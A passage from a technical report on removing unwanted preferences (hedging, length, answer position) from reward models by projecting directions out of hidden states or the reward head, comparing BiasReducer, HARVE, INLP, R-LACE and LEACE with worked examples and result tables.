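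| Version | Correlation | Sign accuracy | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, covariance direction | 0.55 | 0.99 | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |
| Same coordinates, decoder direction | 0.55 | 0.99 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Without natural differences | 0.17 | 1.00 | +4.1 | +11.4 | +1.4 |
| Without rewrites | 0.53 | 0.75 | +4.5 | +13.4 | +5.4 |
| Without the artefact term | 0.55 | 1.00 | +5.4 | +14.7 | +5.5 |

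The top two rows use identical detectors, yet the decoder direction gains almost nothing. This is probably because the decoder learns vectors for reconstructing hidden states, and a vector that does this well can lie nearly at right angles to the reward head. The covariance direction includes everything that moves with the attribute, so removing it has more effect on the score. However, the decoder direction did slightly better for Qwen3-1.7B on JudgeBiasBench (+1.9 against +1.3).

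Dropping the rewrites barely changes the correlation but cuts sign accuracy from 0.99 to 0.75. The coordinates still track the attributes in natural text, but they often move in the wrong direction when someone deliberately changes an attribute, as one would expect if they had partly learned features that tend to occur with it. The effect on the gains is less consistent. For Mistral-7B, all three gains were larger without the rewrites, and for both Mistral-7B and GRM-3B, all three were larger without the artefact term.

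These gains don't clearly show that the covariance direction isolates a bias. On Arena-StyleConflict, always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%, so an overcorrection that made the model favour short answers would look like a success. InternLM2-7B, one of the five models, rose from 50.7% to 67.0%, which could reflect better judgment of quality or a new preference for brevity.

In another ablation, Liu and colleagues estimated the edits from differences between chosen and rejected answers instead of from single answers, and the gains fell by 2.9, 14.8 and 5.9 points on average. The two answers in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways at once, including quality, so this result is not evidence against contrast pairs that differ in only one feature.

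### When the pairs contain more than the feature

Real contrast pairs rarely differ in exactly one respect. The hedge in Fein and colleagues' template, for instance, also lengthens the answer. If hedging shifts the hidden state by $u$ and the longer opening shifts it by $v$, the average difference is $u + v$, and nulling it removes a mixture of the two. To isolate $u$, the developer can put an equally long neutral opening, such as "Here is my response to this question:", in front of the direct answers, measure the average shift it causes, and subtract that from $u + v$. Liu and colleagues make a similar correction for verbosity and emojis, using matched control rewrites.

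Length is harder to isolate. The prompt for the verbose maths solutions included an instruction to give more explanation and context, so the solutions differ in content as well as length. In the open-ended version, the longest of 64 answers to a prompt may also be the most complete, so a direction computed from such answers may contain some of the task signal. The agreement template has a more basic problem because its two texts give different answers. The direction will mix agreement with correctness unless the agreeing answer is right as often as the disagreeing one.

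The direction can also depend on who wrote the texts. In Wu and colleagues' training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contain a concept, while the model under study wrote the examples without it. A difference of means over such data would also capture how the two models' styles differ. Fein and colleagues avoided this for their length pairs by having the same model write both sides.

Liu and colleagues check for such problems by comparing the direction they get from natural differences with the one they get from rewrites, and by testing whether results from two halves of the data agree. The split-half test needs no new data and shows whether the sample is large enough, but it can't detect a flaw present in every pair because both halves would share it. Comparing directions from two different sources is more useful for detecting that kind of flaw.

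### One phrase standing in for all hedging

Fein and colleagues used a single hedge, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", so their direction represents that phrase's effect on the hidden state. It may or may not also represent "probably", "the evidence is mixed" or a paragraph on the limits of a study. Near-perfect classification of these pairs doesn't show that it does, because the classifier only has to recognise one phrase.

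To see whether the direction generalises, Fein and colleagues nulled it and ran the reward models on RewardBench2, whose answers are not built from the template. For each prompt, they compared the answer marked as best with the highest-scoring of the others, and collected the 257 cases in which the edit changed which of the two scored higher. They then asked GPT-5.1 to rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. It rated each answer separately, without information about which one scored higher before or after the edit.

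The answers preferred before the edit averaged 2.40 and those preferred after it averaged 3.29, a difference of 0.89 that is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.00001$ in a paired test). So the direction seems to capture something broader than the phrase, which is encouraging given how narrow the set of pairs is.

The 0.89 shift is small on a ten-point scale, however, and a different edit might have produced part of it. The unedited models penalise hedging, so they tend to prefer less hedged answers, and an edit that reversed some of their choices for unrelated reasons could also raise the average. Repeating the test with a random direction would show how much of the shift is due to this direction. The test also relies on a single judge model and doesn't assess whether the more uncertain answers deserved to win.

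A developer can make the direction less dependent on one phrase with little extra work by writing the pairs with twenty or thirty different hedges, in different positions in the answer. This would average out the features specific to each hedge. Keeping a few hedges out of the pairs and testing the direction on them afterwards would measure how well it generalizes to new hedges.

### A length direction from maths, used on chat

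A direction built from prompts on one subject may also not transfer to prompts on another. Fein and colleagues built their main length direction from maths solutions and nulled it on RewardBench2, which includes chat and safety prompts. The direction transferred very well for DeBERTa, which rewards long answers on both, and nulling it reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07.

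For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret this as the intended effect, because the model penalises verbose maths solutions and the edit compensates by raising the scores of long answers. But on RewardBench2 the model's scores already increased with length, so the edit moved the correlation further from zero. This shows that a correction can be right for the data used to find the direction and doubtful on other data, although a rise in this pooled correlation doesn't prove harm.

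Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of data matters in open-ended settings. For best-of-N selection with AlpacaEval prompts, they used the direction built from AlpacaEval answers rather than the one from maths. Matching the data to the task is a sensible default for confidence as well. If the reward model will score medical advice, at least some of the contrast pairs should be hedged and direct versions of medical advice, even though these take longer to write and check than one-line answers to multiple-choice questions.

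## Subtracting the direction in full or in part

Once a developer has a direction $p$ of length one, the edit takes a single line of arithmetic. Fein and colleagues call it nulling, and it subtracts from each hidden state some or all of its component along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The removal strength $\alpha$ is the fraction of the component subtracted. For the vectors from the first section, $h = (2, 1)$, $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w = (3, -1)$, the component along $p$ is 2 and the score is 5 before the edit. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the component falls to 1 and the score to 4. At $\alpha = 1$ the component is zero and the score is 3. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the edit overshoots, giving a component of −1 and a score of 2.

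### The same edit made in the reward head

If the reward head is linear, the developer can get exactly the same scores without touching any hidden state. Putting $h'$ into the reward head gives

$$w \cdot h' + b = w \cdot h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p) + b = \big(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h + b.$$

So nulling $p$ in every hidden state is equivalent to replacing the reward head $w$ once with

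$$w' = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p.$$

Editing the head is usually more convenient, because the developer changes one vector, saves it with the model, and adds no computation to scoring. It is equivalent to subtracting the direction only when the subtraction acts on the vector that the head takes as input. If a developer subtracts the direction in an earlier layer, the later layers transform the result nonlinearly, and in general no change to the head will reproduce the effect.

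The middle expression also shows that the edit changes a single answer's score by $-\alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$. This change depends only on the answer's component along $p$, so an answer that has this component because it sounds confident gets the same correction as one that has an equal component for some other reason.

The effect on the contrast texts is just as easy to derive. Since $p$ is the difference of means $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ scaled to length one, $\mu_1 - \mu_0 = m\,p$ for some length $m$. After the edit, the gap between the two groups' average scores is

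$$w' \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0) = m\,\big(w \cdot p - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\big) = (1-\alpha)\; w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If hedged answers score 4 points below direct ones on average, $\alpha = 0.5$ leaves a gap of 2 points and $\alpha = 1$ leaves none. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the hedged answers score 2 points higher. These gaps are exact for the texts used to compute $p$ and approximate for new texts of the same kind. They are averages, so a particular hedged answer can still score above or below its direct version at $\alpha = 1$.

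### An example where the edit repairs one ranking and breaks another

Suppose a hidden state has three entries, for correctness, confident wording and completeness, and the reward head is $w = (2, 1, 1)$. A clean direction for confident wording would be $(0, 1, 0)$. But the confident texts in this developer's data were also correct more often, so the difference of means is $p = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. This gives $w \cdot p = 2$, so the edited head is $(2 - 1.2\alpha,\; 1 - 1.6\alpha,\; 1)$.

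Two comparisons show the effect. The first is between a correct but hedged answer, $(0.5, -1, 0)$, and a wrong but confident one, $(-0.5, 1.5, 0)$. The second is between two neutrally worded answers, a correct one with little detail, $(1, 0, 0)$, and a thorough one of doubtful correctness, $(0, 0, 1.5)$.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Reward head | Correct, hedged | Wrong, confident | Correct, brief | Doubtful, thorough |
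|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | (1.64, 0.52, 1) | 0.30 | −0.04 | 1.64 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2, 1) | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | 1.0 | −1.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | (0.2, −1.4, 1) | 1.5 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The unedited model ranks the confident error above the hedged truth. Subtracting the direction at any strength above about 0.18 corrects this, but any strength above about 0.42 also ranks the thorough, doubtful answer above the correct, brief one. The original ranking of that second pair did not depend on wording. It changed because the edit reduced the weight on correctness, so completeness counted for more.

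A test made only of hedged and confident answers would not reveal the damage. In the first comparison, the correct answer's lead keeps growing as $\alpha$ rises, so a developer who checked only that pair would conclude that more removal is better. Partial removal helps here, since strengths between 0.18 and 0.42 get both comparisons right, but it doesn't fix the contamination in the direction. With the clean direction $(0, 1, 0)$, full removal gives the head $(2, 0, 1)$, which ranks both pairs correctly and ignores wording. With the contaminated direction, full removal leaves a weight of −0.6 on confident wording, so the model penalises confidence when correctness is the same.

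### Removing several directions at once

A developer may want to remove several preferences, or one that is represented by several directions. If the directions overlap, subtracting each projection separately removes their shared part twice. For example, let $h = (1, 0, 2)$ and let the directions be $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Subtracting both projections of $h$ leaves $(-0.36, -0.48, 2)$, whose components along both directions are negative instead of zero.

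Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation prevents this. It keeps the first direction, subtracts from the second its component along the first, and rescales what is left to length one. Here the second direction becomes $(0, 0.8, 0)$ and then $(0, 1, 0)$. A third direction would lose its components along both of the first two, and so on. The edit then subtracts each component once:

$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_k (p_k \cdot h)\,p_k.$$

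In the example, full removal now leaves $(0, 0, 2)$. The order of the directions matters only when their strengths differ, because the part that the first direction shares with the others is assigned entirely to the first. When the strengths are equal, the sum depends only on the space the directions span together.

Fein and colleagues used this for answer position in multiple-choice questions, with one direction for each of the positions A to D. If the correct answer appears equally often in each position, the four differences of means add up to zero before rescaling, so only three are independent. The fourth step of Gram–Schmidt then leaves only rounding error, and code that rescales this error to length one would null an arbitrary direction.

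The results for position varied by model. On GSM8K-MC, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For AllenAI-Llama-8B it fell only from 10.8 to 7.9, and for Skywork-Llama-8B it stayed at about 7.6. One possible reason is that Fein and colleagues built the pairs only from correct answers. Full removal makes the average score of a correct answer the same in every position, but accuracy also depends on how the model scores the wrong options in the other positions.

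### What full removal did to hedging

Fein and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ in every experiment except the one on calibration, where the best strength differed between models. Full removal nearly eliminated the average accuracy loss when the correct answer contained a hedge. The table gives each figure before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points, average of four datasets) | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer, GSM8K-MC | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer, GSM8K-MC |
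|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 32.0% → 50.8% | 26.7% → 46.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 25.4% → 58.6% | 1.8% → 52.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 47.1% → 78.1% | 3.3% → 65.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 35.1% → 68.2% | 5.6% → 57.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 26.5% → 68.1% | 0.7% → 60.2% |

The two negative values mean that these models became slightly more accurate when the correct answer was hedged. Full removal sets the average score gap to zero only on the examples used to find the direction, so it is unsurprising that accuracy on other questions overshoots slightly. The most serious error, scoring a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one, became less common for all five models on all four datasets.

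The drawback is that the models lost much of their preference for direct wording where they should have it. On GSM8K-MC questions where Skywork-Qwen-8B ranked the plain answers correctly, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer every time before the edit, but only 73.6% of the time after it. In the remaining quarter of cases, it now prefers a needlessly hedged version of an answer it ranks as correct. The next table gives the share of cases in which the direct correct answer scored higher than the hedged one after full removal, split as before by whether the model ranked the plain answers correctly.

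| Reward model, after full removal | GSM8K-MC: plain ranking right | GSM8K-MC: plain ranking wrong | PlausibleQA: plain ranking right | PlausibleQA: plain ranking wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 61.9% | 40.1% | 59.8% | 37.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 66.8% | 44.6% | 65.1% | 27.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 73.6% | 60.8% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 73.3% | 47.2% | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 59.9% | 50.8% | 74.3% | 23.1% |

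These figures are the best evidence that the edit removed the unwanted part of the preference and kept some of the useful part. On GSM8K-MC, where the four newer models had almost always preferred direct wording, the two groups now differ by 9 to 26 points. A large flat bonus for direct wording had apparently hidden a smaller preference that follows correctness. Fein and colleagues conclude that every edited model prefers direct wording when it ranks the plain answers correctly and hedged wording when it doesn't. This is true on average over the four datasets, but on GSM8K-MC two of the Skywork models still preferred direct wording in most of the cases they got wrong.

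Changing the strength $\alpha$ would not bring both groups to their targets. Because every pair uses the same hedge, the edit moves the score difference between direct and hedged wording by roughly the same amount in each pair. A lower $\alpha$ would leave more of the flat bonus, which helps on questions the model ranks correctly and hurts on the others. A higher $\alpha$ would reduce confident wording on wrong answers but add needless hedges to right ones, so the developer has to decide which error is worse.

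### What full removal did to length

The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test described earlier, which pairs a correct solution, either concise or padded, with a wrong solution of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Gap between the two (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 → −3.0 |
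| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 → −5.5 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B gained the most, rising from 56.2% to 75.5% on verbose correct answers with no loss on concise ones. The same formula lowered DeBERTa's scores for long answers and raised the newer models' scores for them. The formula makes the right adjustment automatically because the correction contains $w \cdot p$, which is positive when the head rewards length and negative when the head penalises it.

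DeBERTa's 83.7% accuracy before the edit came from choosing the longer text, so its fall to 46.6% is not evidence of damage. The edit achieved little for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose gain of 2.1 points is not statistically significant. In this model, padding may raise the scores of some solutions and lower those of others. Equalising the averages would then leave many individual errors in place.

### Choosing the strength

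Full removal is a natural default when the contrast pairs are clean, because it sets the average gap to zero. When the direction contains some task signal, as in the three-axis example, the developer needs a rule that accounts for how much task signal the edit removes.

Liu and colleagues, whose BiasReducer method the previous section described, set a budget for that cost. They edit the reward head with the formula above, using the scaled covariance direction as $p$, and choose a strength for each attribute as follows:

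1. Try each strength in a fixed list of candidates.
2. Measure how much each one changes the scores of the training answers, on average and ignoring sign.
3. Measure how much accuracy each one loses on 13,172 held-out preference pairs.
4. Discard every strength that loses more than two percentage points.
5. Of those left, take the one that changes the scores most.

If every nonzero strength breaks the budget, the method leaves that attribute alone.

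The edit changes an answer's score by $\alpha\,|w \cdot p|\,|p \cdot h|$, which is proportional to $\alpha$, so the largest strength always produces the largest score change. The method therefore takes the largest candidate strength that stays within the budget. At $\alpha = 1$, the score no longer covaries with the attribute, and Liu and colleagues note that this point closely resembles LEACE, an erasure method that also takes account of how the hidden states vary. If held-out accuracy stays high enough, the method goes past 1 and makes the model penalise what it used to reward.

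The budget is also hard to interpret as a limit on lost task signal, because the held-out pairs come from the same preference data as the training pairs. If the judges liked confident wording, a perfect correction would disagree with some of their choices and lose accuracy, so a budget of zero could rule out a good edit. A loss of two points averaged over 13,000 mixed pairs could also hide a much larger loss on one kind of question.

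Liu and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points, averaged across five reward models, when the method corrects one attribute per dataset.

| Strength | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every attribute | +1.3 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| 1 for every attribute | +7.7 | +12.6 | +4.1 |
| One shared value, chosen on held-out pairs | +5.0 | +9.7 | +4.2 |
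| A separate value for each attribute | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |

Choosing a separate strength for each model worked best on two benchmarks, but full removal beat it by 1.5 points on RM-Bench-Hard. That lead comes from GRM-8B, which gained 22.8 points with full removal and only 9.2 with its separately chosen strength. Without GRM-8B, the average gain would be 3.9 points for full removal and 5.4 for separate strengths. Since GRM-8B's gains grew with strength, the budget, which allowed a loss of at most two points on ordinary preference pairs, probably kept its strength below 1. If so, staying within the budget meant giving up more than 13 points on RM-Bench-Hard. Whether that was wise depends on whether the benchmark or the ordinary pairs better represent the answers the model will have to score.

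For InternLM2-7B, the separately chosen strengths raised the Arena-StyleConflict gain from 4.3 to 16.3 points, most likely because they exceeded 1. Since the shorter answer always wins on that benchmark, the extra gain may be overcorrection. A developer who tunes the strength on such a test will tend to set it too high. Including pairs where the longer or more confident answer is better would reveal the overcorrection.

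BiasReducer can also combine up to four corrections. It starts with the attribute most relevant to the new dataset, edits the head, and applies the next correction to the edited head. It applies the two-point budget to all the edits together and tests smaller strengths if they exceed it. Average gains rose to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on the three benchmarks, only modestly above those from a single correction. Because the method doesn't orthogonalise the directions, a later edit can partly undo an earlier one. If the first edit makes the head orthogonal to $p_1$ and the second fully removes an overlapping $p_2$, the head's component along $p_1$ becomes $-(w \cdot p_2)(p_2 \cdot p_1)$, which is generally not zero.

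### HARVE: editing the head against specified failures

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the reward head in the same way but starts from examples of failure. This earlier method, from a group that overlaps with the BiasReducer team, requires the developer to specify the bias in advance. Each example pairs a good ("gold") answer with a "hacked" version containing one deliberate flaw that a reward model might fail to penalize or even reward.

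The benchmark has 1,203 such pairs in 13 patterns. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the questions and gold answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each gold answer to include the flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark. One of the legal patterns, hedge stripping, is close to this report's running case. The hacked answer drops words such as "likely" and "generally" and states its conclusion as certain, with almost no change in length. Before any edit, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the gold answer higher in only 21% of these pairs, and the other seven models did so in 40% to 77%.

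HARVE then takes these steps for each reward model:

1. Use the training pairs to find the three or four legal patterns on which the model does worst.
2. Within each pattern, keep only the pairs that fooled the model, meaning those in which the hacked answer scored higher.
3. Average the difference between the hacked and gold hidden states over these pairs, and scale it to length one.
4. Compute an orthonormal basis for the space that the directions span, using singular value decomposition. This does the same job as Gram–Schmidt and makes it easy to drop directions that duplicate others.
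5. Subtract from $w$ its component in that space, multiplied by $\alpha$.

Step 2 is necessary because the two answers in each pair differ in quality. In patterns where the model usually gets the ranking right, the average difference over all pairs points towards lower scores, and removing it would erase a correct preference. Liu and colleagues report that keeping only the fooled pairs raised the average cosine similarity between the direction and the reward head from −0.05 to 0.24. They take this as a sign that the fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards, but the value had to be positive, because a pair counts as fooled only if $w \cdot (h_{\text{hacked}} - h_{\text{gold}})$ is positive. Each direction also comes from only about nine fooled pairs, and sometimes three, so it probably contains much that is specific to those questions.

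The difference in quality also explains why HARVE's chosen strengths all exceed 1. By the formula for the gap, full removal (a strength of 1) only gives the gold and hacked answers the same average score over the fooled pairs, so putting the gold answers ahead takes a higher strength. For pairs that differ only in wording, a strength above 1 replaces one bias with its opposite, but here the developer wants that reversal, at least on answers like those in the pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which the better answer won, before and after the edit.

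| Reward model | Strength | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% | 56.9% → 62.0% |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% | 59.6% → 59.5% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% | 53.0% → 56.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% | 69.4% → 70.9% |
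| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% | 44.4% → 65.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% | 50.5% → 54.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% | 54.7% → 61.2% |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% | 62.7% → 63.8% |

The gains on targeted patterns are large for every model. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points, though their per-model figures average 24.0. They also report that all eight models improved on the other patterns, but by their own figures three got slightly worse. Part of the targeted gain may come from recognising GPT-5-mini's rewriting, since it wrote the hacked legal answers in both the training and test pairs.

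The published results after the edit include hedge stripping only as part of a group of three patterns. In GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the group rose from 64.8% to 89.5%. Even if the edited model made no errors on the other two patterns, it must have reached at least 69% on hedge stripping, up from 21%. But the hedges in these legal answers are appropriate, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the edited models also came to favour needless hedges in simple factual answers.

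Liu and colleagues also split each direction into a part that reflects general style, such as elaboration and confidence, and a remainder. On average, removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points and removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, but removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They infer that the failures arise from interactions between directions. A simpler explanation may be that accuracy changes only when a ranking flips. If a gold answer's reward trails by 3 and each part adds 2 to the gap, the gold answer moves ahead only when both parts are removed.

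The RM-Bench-Hard averages hide losses like the one in the three-axis example. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gained 3.6 points overall, but its accuracy on maths fell from 36.2% to 28.9% while its accuracy on chat doubled. Skywork-V2-Qwen3 lost 7 points on code. Liu and colleagues also tried strengths from 0 to 3 and chose the one that did best on the targeted patterns "while balancing the performance on RM-Bench", so an overall gain on that benchmark partly reflects that choice. To get an unbiased estimate of the loss of accuracy, a developer needs a third set of answers that wasn't used to find the direction or choose the strength, with results broken down by type of question.

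## Erasing everything a linear classifier can find

Full removal gives hedged and direct answers the same average score, but a classifier may still distinguish them from the hidden state. Concept erasure is meant to prevent this. A developer needs it when something other than the current reward head will use the hidden state, such as a later layer or a new head trained on the edited vectors.

Subtracting one direction can leave some of the unwanted signal behind. In the example from the section on finding directions, the hidden state was $h = (z + q,\; q)$, where $z$ is tone (1 for confident, −1 for hedged) and $q$ is quality. Nulling the direction of the perfect classifier, $(1, -1)$, left $(q + z/2,\; q + z/2)$, and both entries still contain $z$. If $q$ is normally distributed with variance 1, a new classifier that adds the entries identifies the tone 69% of the time.

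One subtraction also may not be enough if the feature has three values, such as low, medium and high confidence, because the group averages can then differ along two directions.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed repeating the subtraction until no linear classifier works. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), runs as follows:

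1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the hidden states, and scale its weights to length one.
2. Null that direction in every hidden state.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited hidden states and null its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.
5. Combine all the subtractions into one edit.

Each classifier trains only on what the earlier rounds left behind, so its weights are at right angles to all the earlier ones. With directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the combined edit is therefore

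$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i \cdot h)\,v_i.$$

For a feature with two values, every round costs the hidden state one dimension.

A classifier may fail to predict a feature across a whole dataset but succeed within part of it. In a set of biographies, for example, it might fail to predict gender overall but succeed among nurses. To handle such cases, Ravfogel and colleagues also describe training each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen task class. A developer working on hedging could train each round's classifier on only correct or only incorrect answers, chosen at random.

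### The original experiments

The first experiment tried to remove gender information from GloVe word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. A linear classifier separated words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%, so the vectors still contained gender information.

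Ravfogel and colleagues also compared learned directions with hand-picked ones. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from word pairs such as "woman" and "man". A hedging direction built from a handful of phrases could likewise miss much of what a linear classifier can find.

A second experiment is closer to the situation in a reward model, because the feature was correlated with the task. The task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the feature to remove was whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of African American English among the happy tweets and reversed the proportions among the sad ones. They retrained the last layer on the edited vectors. The gap in the table is the difference between the two dialect groups in how often the classifier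 recognised the correct sentiment.

| Share of African American English among happy tweets | Accuracy, before → after INLP | Gap between groups, before → after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.15 |

Some of the accuracy lost at 80% had come from using dialect as a clue to sentiment, which the edit was meant to prevent. But accuracy fell to 0.67, well below the 0.75 of the balanced case, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment as well. A similar loss is likely with preference data in which confident answers are more often correct.

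The third experiment used 393,423 short biographies covering 28 professions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds to remove gender from vectors produced by the language model BERT. Accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the average gap between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

### What the extra rounds cost

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The number of rounds is weak evidence for this, as the two-entry example shows. After the first round, what remains lies along $(1, 1)$. The second classifier uses that direction and the second round removes it, leaving $(0, 0)$. INLP has deleted quality along with confidence, whereas subtracting the difference of means, $(1, 0)$, would have hidden the tone in one step and left $(0, q)$.

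*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that a classifier trained to detect one feature may also rely on features that the task needs, so removing the classifier's direction removes those features too. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) cites this work as showing, in theory and in experiments, that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of a representation.

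In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared one projection along the difference of means with 35 rounds of INLP on the gender experiments. The single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less, as measured by the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP scored better on one test of stereotyped associations, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that it was removing subtler traces of bias, partly because most of its effects appeared only after linear classifiers had already stopped working.

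The stopping point is also somewhat arbitrary. On 500 held-out texts, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a classifier could score 53% whether or not a trace of the feature remains. A cautious developer will run more rounds, each of which shrinks the hidden state further. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that enough rounds will shrink it to zero.

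### R-LACE: a game between a projection and a classifier

INLP finds the best classifier and then removes whatever that classifier happened to use. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead look for the removal that would hurt the best possible classifier most. They set this up as a game:

$$\min_{v}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\; \sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\; v \cdot P h_n\big).$$

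One player chooses the classifier's weights $v$ to minimize the prediction error $\ell$, while the other chooses a projection $P$, which deletes $k$ directions from every hidden state, to maximize it. The developer should use the smallest $k$ that raises the error to its maximum, since every deleted direction may contain something useful.

If the classifier is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution with $k = 1$. The direction to delete is the covariance between the hidden state and the feature, which for a two-valued feature is parallel to the difference of means. The first round of INLP would instead delete the direction of the regression weights, which are this covariance multiplied by the inverse of the hidden states' covariance matrix. The weights generally point in a different direction, which is why INLP can take more rounds than necessary.

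No such formula exists for a logistic classifier, and the search is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues relax the problem by also allowing these averages, hence the name relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE). The algorithm alternates between improving the classifier and improving the removal.

### LEACE: equal averages are enough

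Belrose and colleagues replaced the search with a formula, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). It relies on a theorem that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average hidden state. The theorem holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the usual logistic loss.

Equal averages are enough because the loss is convex, so replacing each hidden state with its group's average cannot raise the average loss of any linear predictor. If the group averages are equal, this replacement gives every text the same hidden state, and the predictor makes the same guess for all of them. The original predictor therefore did no better than a constant guess.

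For the converse, start with a logistic classifier whose weights are all zero and whose constant matches the share $s$ of texts that have the feature. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is

$$-\,s(1-s)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Unless the averages are equal, a small step along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant guess.

Nulling the difference of means, the simple method of the previous section, makes the two averages equal when applied at full strength. By the theorem, it therefore already defeats every linear predictor of a two-valued feature on the texts used to compute the direction. Belrose and colleagues point this out for the single projection that Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested.

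*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can still be informative under AUC, which depends on rankings. Suppose every hedged answer has a component of 0 along some direction, while three quarters of direct answers have 1 and the rest have −3. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression cannot use this direction to separate them. But a reward head with a positive weight on it would score the direct answer higher in 75% of comparisons. A developer should therefore check win rates as well as averages after any of these edits.

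### Making the smallest change

Many edits produce equal averages, and they differ in how much else they change. To remove the direction $p$ completely, an edit can measure each hidden state with some vector $u$ and subtract that much of $p$:

$$h' = h - \big(u \cdot (h - \bar h)\big)\,p, \qquad u \cdot p = 1.$$

The condition $u \cdot p = 1$ ensures that a shift along $p$ disappears. Plain nulling uses $u = p$, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. LEACE chooses $u$ to minimize the average squared change.

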